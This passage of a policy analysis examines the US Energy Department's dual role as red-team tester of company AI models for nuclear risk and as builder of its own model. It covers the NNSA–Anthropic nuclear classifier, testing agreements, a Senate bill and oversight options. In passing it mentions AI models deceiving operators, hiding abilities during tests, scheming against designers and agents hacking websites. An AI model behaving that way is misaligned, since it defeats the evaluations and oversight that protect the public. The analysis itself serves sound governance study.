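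The stronger objection is that Argonne's model would be on an open-science machine, not a classified network. DOE could apply stricter controls to part of a machine during a long run, but NNSA's record with weapons data is little evidence of how well an open facility would protect a model.

Protecting a model from theft also does not make it safe to use. An NNSA model could give wrong advice about a weapon component or deceive its operators even if its weights never leave the building. Finding such faults requires independent testers, all of whom would need clearances.

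## DOE as tester of company models and builder of its own

DOE employs many of the people who have the clearances and weapons knowledge needed for weapons-related tests of AI models, and some of them have tested companies' models since 2024. If DOE also trained a frontier-scale model, it would be judging its own model as well as other developers' models.

### NNSA's tests of company models

A company can't easily check on its own whether its model reveals nuclear secrets, because most of its staff don't know the secrets and officials aren't allowed to tell them. In April 2024, NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to see whether people could use it to help develop weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment. The pilot later included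 Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was due to run until February 2025.

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25; Biden, 2024) made this kind of testing a standing task for DOE. It required DOE to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of NNSA receiving it, testing the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning. At least once a year, DOE had to send the President a summary of each evaluation and recommend any corrective action.

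NSM-25 also partly covered federal developers. DOE had to prepare to receive the government's own models for testing, along with open-weight and proprietary ones. Agencies that released general-purpose models trained heavily on biological or chemical data had to follow the Commerce Department's safety guidance "as appropriate and feasible". The requirement was weak, but it was one of very few federal safety rules aimed at agencies that build models.

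### The nuclear classifier

After a year of red-teaming, NNSA and Anthropic built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into harmless and concerning ones. NNSA supplied a list of warning signs at a low enough classification level to share, and Anthropic turned the list into software. They tested the classifier on artificial prompts to avoid exposing users' conversations or nuclear secrets. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number of prompts at more than 300.

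Anthropic reported in August 2025 that the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones and was right 96.2% of the time overall. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. With 300 prompts, that would be about 220 concerning ones and only 80 harmless ones, and the classifier would have missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

Eighty harmless conversations are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 50 would have a one in five chance of getting all 80 right. If the same classifier screened 10,000 real conversations about nuclear topics, ten of them dangerous, it would flag nine or ten of the dangerous ones and about 200 harmless ones. In real use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East. A second program that reviewed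 flagged conversations as a group correctly classed them as harmless, so the classifier seems useful mainly as a first filter.

DOE could use something similar on Argonne's inference service, though not on downloaded copies of an open-weight model.

### Work with the Commerce Department

In November 2024, the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute formed a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) to coordinate tests across the government. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists DOE and ten of its laboratories among the first members. Members share expertise, develop tests and red-team models together, covering biology, chemistry and cyberattacks as well as nuclear weapons. Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI still chairs the group, which had members from more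 than ten agencies by May 2026.

CAISI gets models through voluntary agreements with companies. MeriTalk reported that CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, after renegotiating older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Companies may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed, and evaluators from other agencies can take part through TRAINS, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. NNSA can therefore help test a company's model without its own agreement with that company.

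### What changed in 2026

The President's February order to stop using Anthropic's products put NNSA's oldest testing partnership in doubt. PBS reported that the Pentagon got six months to phase them out, while most agencies had to stop immediately. NNSA is part of DOE, not the Pentagon, so it apparently had to stop immediately too. Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* reported that DOE began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of the company's technology. A strict reading of the order would have stopped NNSA from testing Claude as well as using it, and the government would have known less about a model it distrusted.

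Two documents in June changed DOE's formal role. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, assigned the new classified tests of cyber abilities to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and does not name DOE. Three days later, NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, and with it DOE's duty to test models for nuclear risk and report to the President every year.

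The public text of NSPM-11 does not replace that duty. In it, the White House directs the Secretary of Energy to develop AI for national security missions through Genesis and to help companies protect their technology, possibly through joint red-teaming. DOE's public instructions have thus moved from testing models towards building them.

NNSA may well have continued testing. It doesn't need a presidential memorandum to accept a model from a willing company, and the classified annex to NSPM-11 could contain a new testing duty. The Department of Energy's undated national security page, *AI*, still describes NNSA as the government's lead for testing frontier models for nuclear risk, but it may predate June.

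The voluntary testing framework under Executive Order 14409 is also hard to assess. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes an exemption that could well cover Genesis-Science-1. Exempting lower-cost models makes sense if they are weak, but DOE should have its own model tested anyway because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release.

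### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill introduced on September 29, 2025 by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would make testing of advanced AI systems mandatory and put DOE in charge of it. The bill defines an advanced AI system as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a resolution approving it. Anthropic says most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less compute than this threshold, so the programme could miss some very capable models.

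Developers above the threshold would have to take part and, on request, give the Secretary their code, training data, weights and training details. Nobody could deploy a model without complying, and open-source release would count as deployment. The fine would be at least $1 million a day. At that rate, fines would take about 20 weeks to reach $140 million, which is what renting chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run might cost. A large company could afford the minimum fine for some time, but the bill sets no maximum.

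DOE would have 90 days to set up the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Its classified tests would go well beyond nuclear knowledge, covering risks including loss of control and "scheming behavior", which the bill defines as deceiving designers or operators. After 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system. The programme would also develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, potentially including nationalisation.

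The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. In September 2026 its sponsors pressed congressional leaders for a vote, citing incidents in which AI agents had hacked public websites. But House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting past the November election, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Like the other federal AI bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

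### Would DOE's own model have to pass?

To deploy a model under the bill, a developer would have to take part in testing and hand over information, but the model would not have to pass the tests. If tests showed that a model could help make a nerve agent, the developer would receive a report identifying the risk but could still release the model unless another law prevented it.

UChicago Argonne would have to take part if it trained a model for public use that was above the threshold. The bill covers any "person" who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a model for use in interstate or foreign commerce. DOE itself is probably not covered, because the bill does not define "person" and the Supreme Court presumes that the word excludes the federal government, as it did in *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019). The bill would probably not cover a secret NNSA model either,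 because nobody would use it in commerce.

The phrase "substantially modifies" could also cover a laboratory that tuned a company's frontier-scale model, which California's law probably would not cover. But the bill sets no threshold for what is substantial. Genesis-Science-1 would almost certainly be too small to be covered.

In the case of Argonne's model, a DOE contractor would comply by giving DOE the weights of a model DOE had ordered. The bill calls for independent outside assessments only "to the extent feasible" and does not provide for the Secretary to step aside when the model is DOE's own.

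### The conflict of interest

In September 2026, ARI (2026) (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) and other organisations asked the Senate to require audits of AI models that are both mandatory and independent. A government auditor can be independent of Anthropic or OpenAI. It can't be independent of a government developer if both answer to the same official. The argument against giving DOE both jobs goes roughly like this:

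1. DOE would judge models from companies that compete with it or supply it.
2. It would hold those companies' confidential material and test results.
3. The officials who wanted DOE's own model to succeed would have authority over the people testing it.
4. People with a stake in a result often lean towards it, even when they are trying to be fair.
5. Outsiders would therefore have good reason to doubt DOE's results, particularly for its own model.

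The concern that DOE might test its rivals' models unfairly is weak at present, because DOE has trained nothing that competes with Claude or Gemini, and a bad result for Anthropic would do little for AuroraGPT. The concern about testing suppliers is much stronger. When Anthropic announced its partnership with the Genesis Mission, it listed the nuclear classifier among its past projects with DOE and said it hoped to expand its work with the department. DOE could be too lenient with a supplier its scientists relied on, or too harsh with one that had angered the White House.

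Confidential material is a practical problem even if everyone is honest, because the laboratories badly need the training methods that companies keep secret. An engineer who studied a company's code for a safety test and later joined AuroraGPT would find it hard to forget what worked. The federal law against leaking trade secrets is aimed at government employees, but most laboratory staff work for contractors. The law also deals with disclosing secrets rather than learning from them. Executive Order 14409 requires protections for intellectual property and limits on how the government uses what companies share, while the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has no such requirements. Outsiders might also steal the material, and CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* warns that close ties between laboratories and AI companies make theft more damaging.

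The third premise is the most serious for a federal developer. The Secretary runs the Genesis Mission and would also run the testing programme. A Secretary who had promised the White House a leading model would receive the report on whether that model was dangerous. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, DOE's predecessor, largely because the commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

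### Do builders make better testers?

Defenders of a combined role can argue that people who train models know where to look for faults, and this is partly right. It takes skill in training models to fine-tune one to find out what a malicious user could make it do, or to notice that a model has hidden an ability during a test. Cook and Pruet, both affiliated with Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) that NNSA's laboratories must adapt quickly to AI-enabled threats, which would be difficult without people who understand the technology closely.

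But testers can get that experience without working for the official who wants the model released. Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models without training frontier models of its own. In the classifier project, NNSA mainly contributed its knowledge of weapons, and Anthropic built the classifier. Testers could also practise on small models, or work at a company before joining the testing team.

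### How separate are NNSA and the Office of Science?

Another reply is that NNSA would test a model built under the Office of Science. By law, NNSA's staff take orders from their own administrator and, through the administrator, from the Secretary, but not from other DOE officials. So Darío Gil, who oversees the Office of Science and directs Genesis, could not order NNSA to change a test result.

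The Secretary could, however, because both lines of authority lead to that office. The Secretary can delegate authority over NNSA's administrator only to the deputy secretary, who also chairs DOE's AI governance board. NNSA's three laboratories also take part in Genesis, and if NNSA trained a model on El Capitan, it would be testing its own work.

Some of the testers come from outside NNSA. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which the Office of Science oversees, joined TRAINS as one of its ten laboratories (PNNL, 2024). The Office of Science grades both Pacific Northwest and Argonne every year, and the grades affect what it pays their contractors. A Pacific Northwest tester who found a serious fault in Argonne's model would be giving bad news to the office that grades the tester's own laboratory.

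### Could another agency test DOE's model?

The best reply to the concern about DOE testing its own model is that CAISI, whose director answers to the Secretary of Commerce, could test Argonne's model for help with cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. CAISI has worked with most of the leading companies and could compare DOE's model with theirs. But its agreements are voluntary, and it can't make DOE submit a model or delay a release. Both departments also answer to the President, who could overrule them and release the model.

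Nuclear tests are harder to move to another agency because NNSA has most of the expertise. The Defense Department also has people with access to Restricted Data, who could repeat a sample of NNSA's tests. Alternatively, NNSA could run the tests while CAISI chose the questions and received the results directly, so that the Secretary of Energy would not be the first to interpret them.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to a similar arrangement at the NSA, whose director both helps set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it. The article proposes federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory as independent assessors, because AI developers don't fund them. Nearly all the DOE laboratories are also such centres, so an independent assessor of DOE's own model would need a sponsor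 other than DOE, as the Defense Department's centres have.

### Who could check a federal developer

Several bodies could examine DOE's decisions, though none of them has a standing duty to test its models.

| Overseer | What it can compel | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DOE's inspector general | Any DOE record, and documents from contractors by subpoena | Can recommend changes but not stop a release; the President can remove the inspector general |
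| Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress | Agency records, by lawsuit if necessary | The President or budget director can block access to some records; GAO cannot order changes |
| Congress | Documents and testimony by subpoena; by passing a law, it can ban a release or require tests | Officials can resist subpoenas for months or years, and a new law normally needs the President's signature |
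| Outside evaluators with clearances | Only what a contract or law gives them | DOE can choose them, limit their access or decline to invite them |

DOE's inspector general has the best access to records. The Secretary is not allowed to block an audit, and investigators could find out whether managers had rewritten a test report. But the office's independence is limited, since President Trump dismissed DOE's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. GAO is more independent of the President and publishes most of its reports. However, its audits often take a year or more, and people could download an open-weight model many thousands of times before one is finished.

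Both bodies are better at checking whether DOE followed a procedure than at judging whether a biology test was difficult enough. Outside evaluators could judge that, but they need a legal right to see the model. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees physical safety at DOE's weapons sites, already has a similar right. It can subpoena evidence about the sites, and the Secretary must publicly accept or reject its recommendations. Congress could give a similar board access to DOE's AI models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that Congress consider whether to require federal testing before release, since developers can decline to take part in a voluntary system.

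If DOE kept its testing secret, anyone could still test Argonne's open-weight model after its release, but they would not know what DOE had found beforehand or whether its testers had objected. Only cleared staff of the inspector general, GAO and a few congressional committees could look into the testing of a secret NNSA model.

DOE could still publish much about a model's testing without revealing weapon information. It could say which organisation tested the model, whether the testers had the weights and were allowed to fine-tune them, when they finished, and whether they advised against release. If DOE released the model against their advice, Congress would at least know to ask for the classified report.
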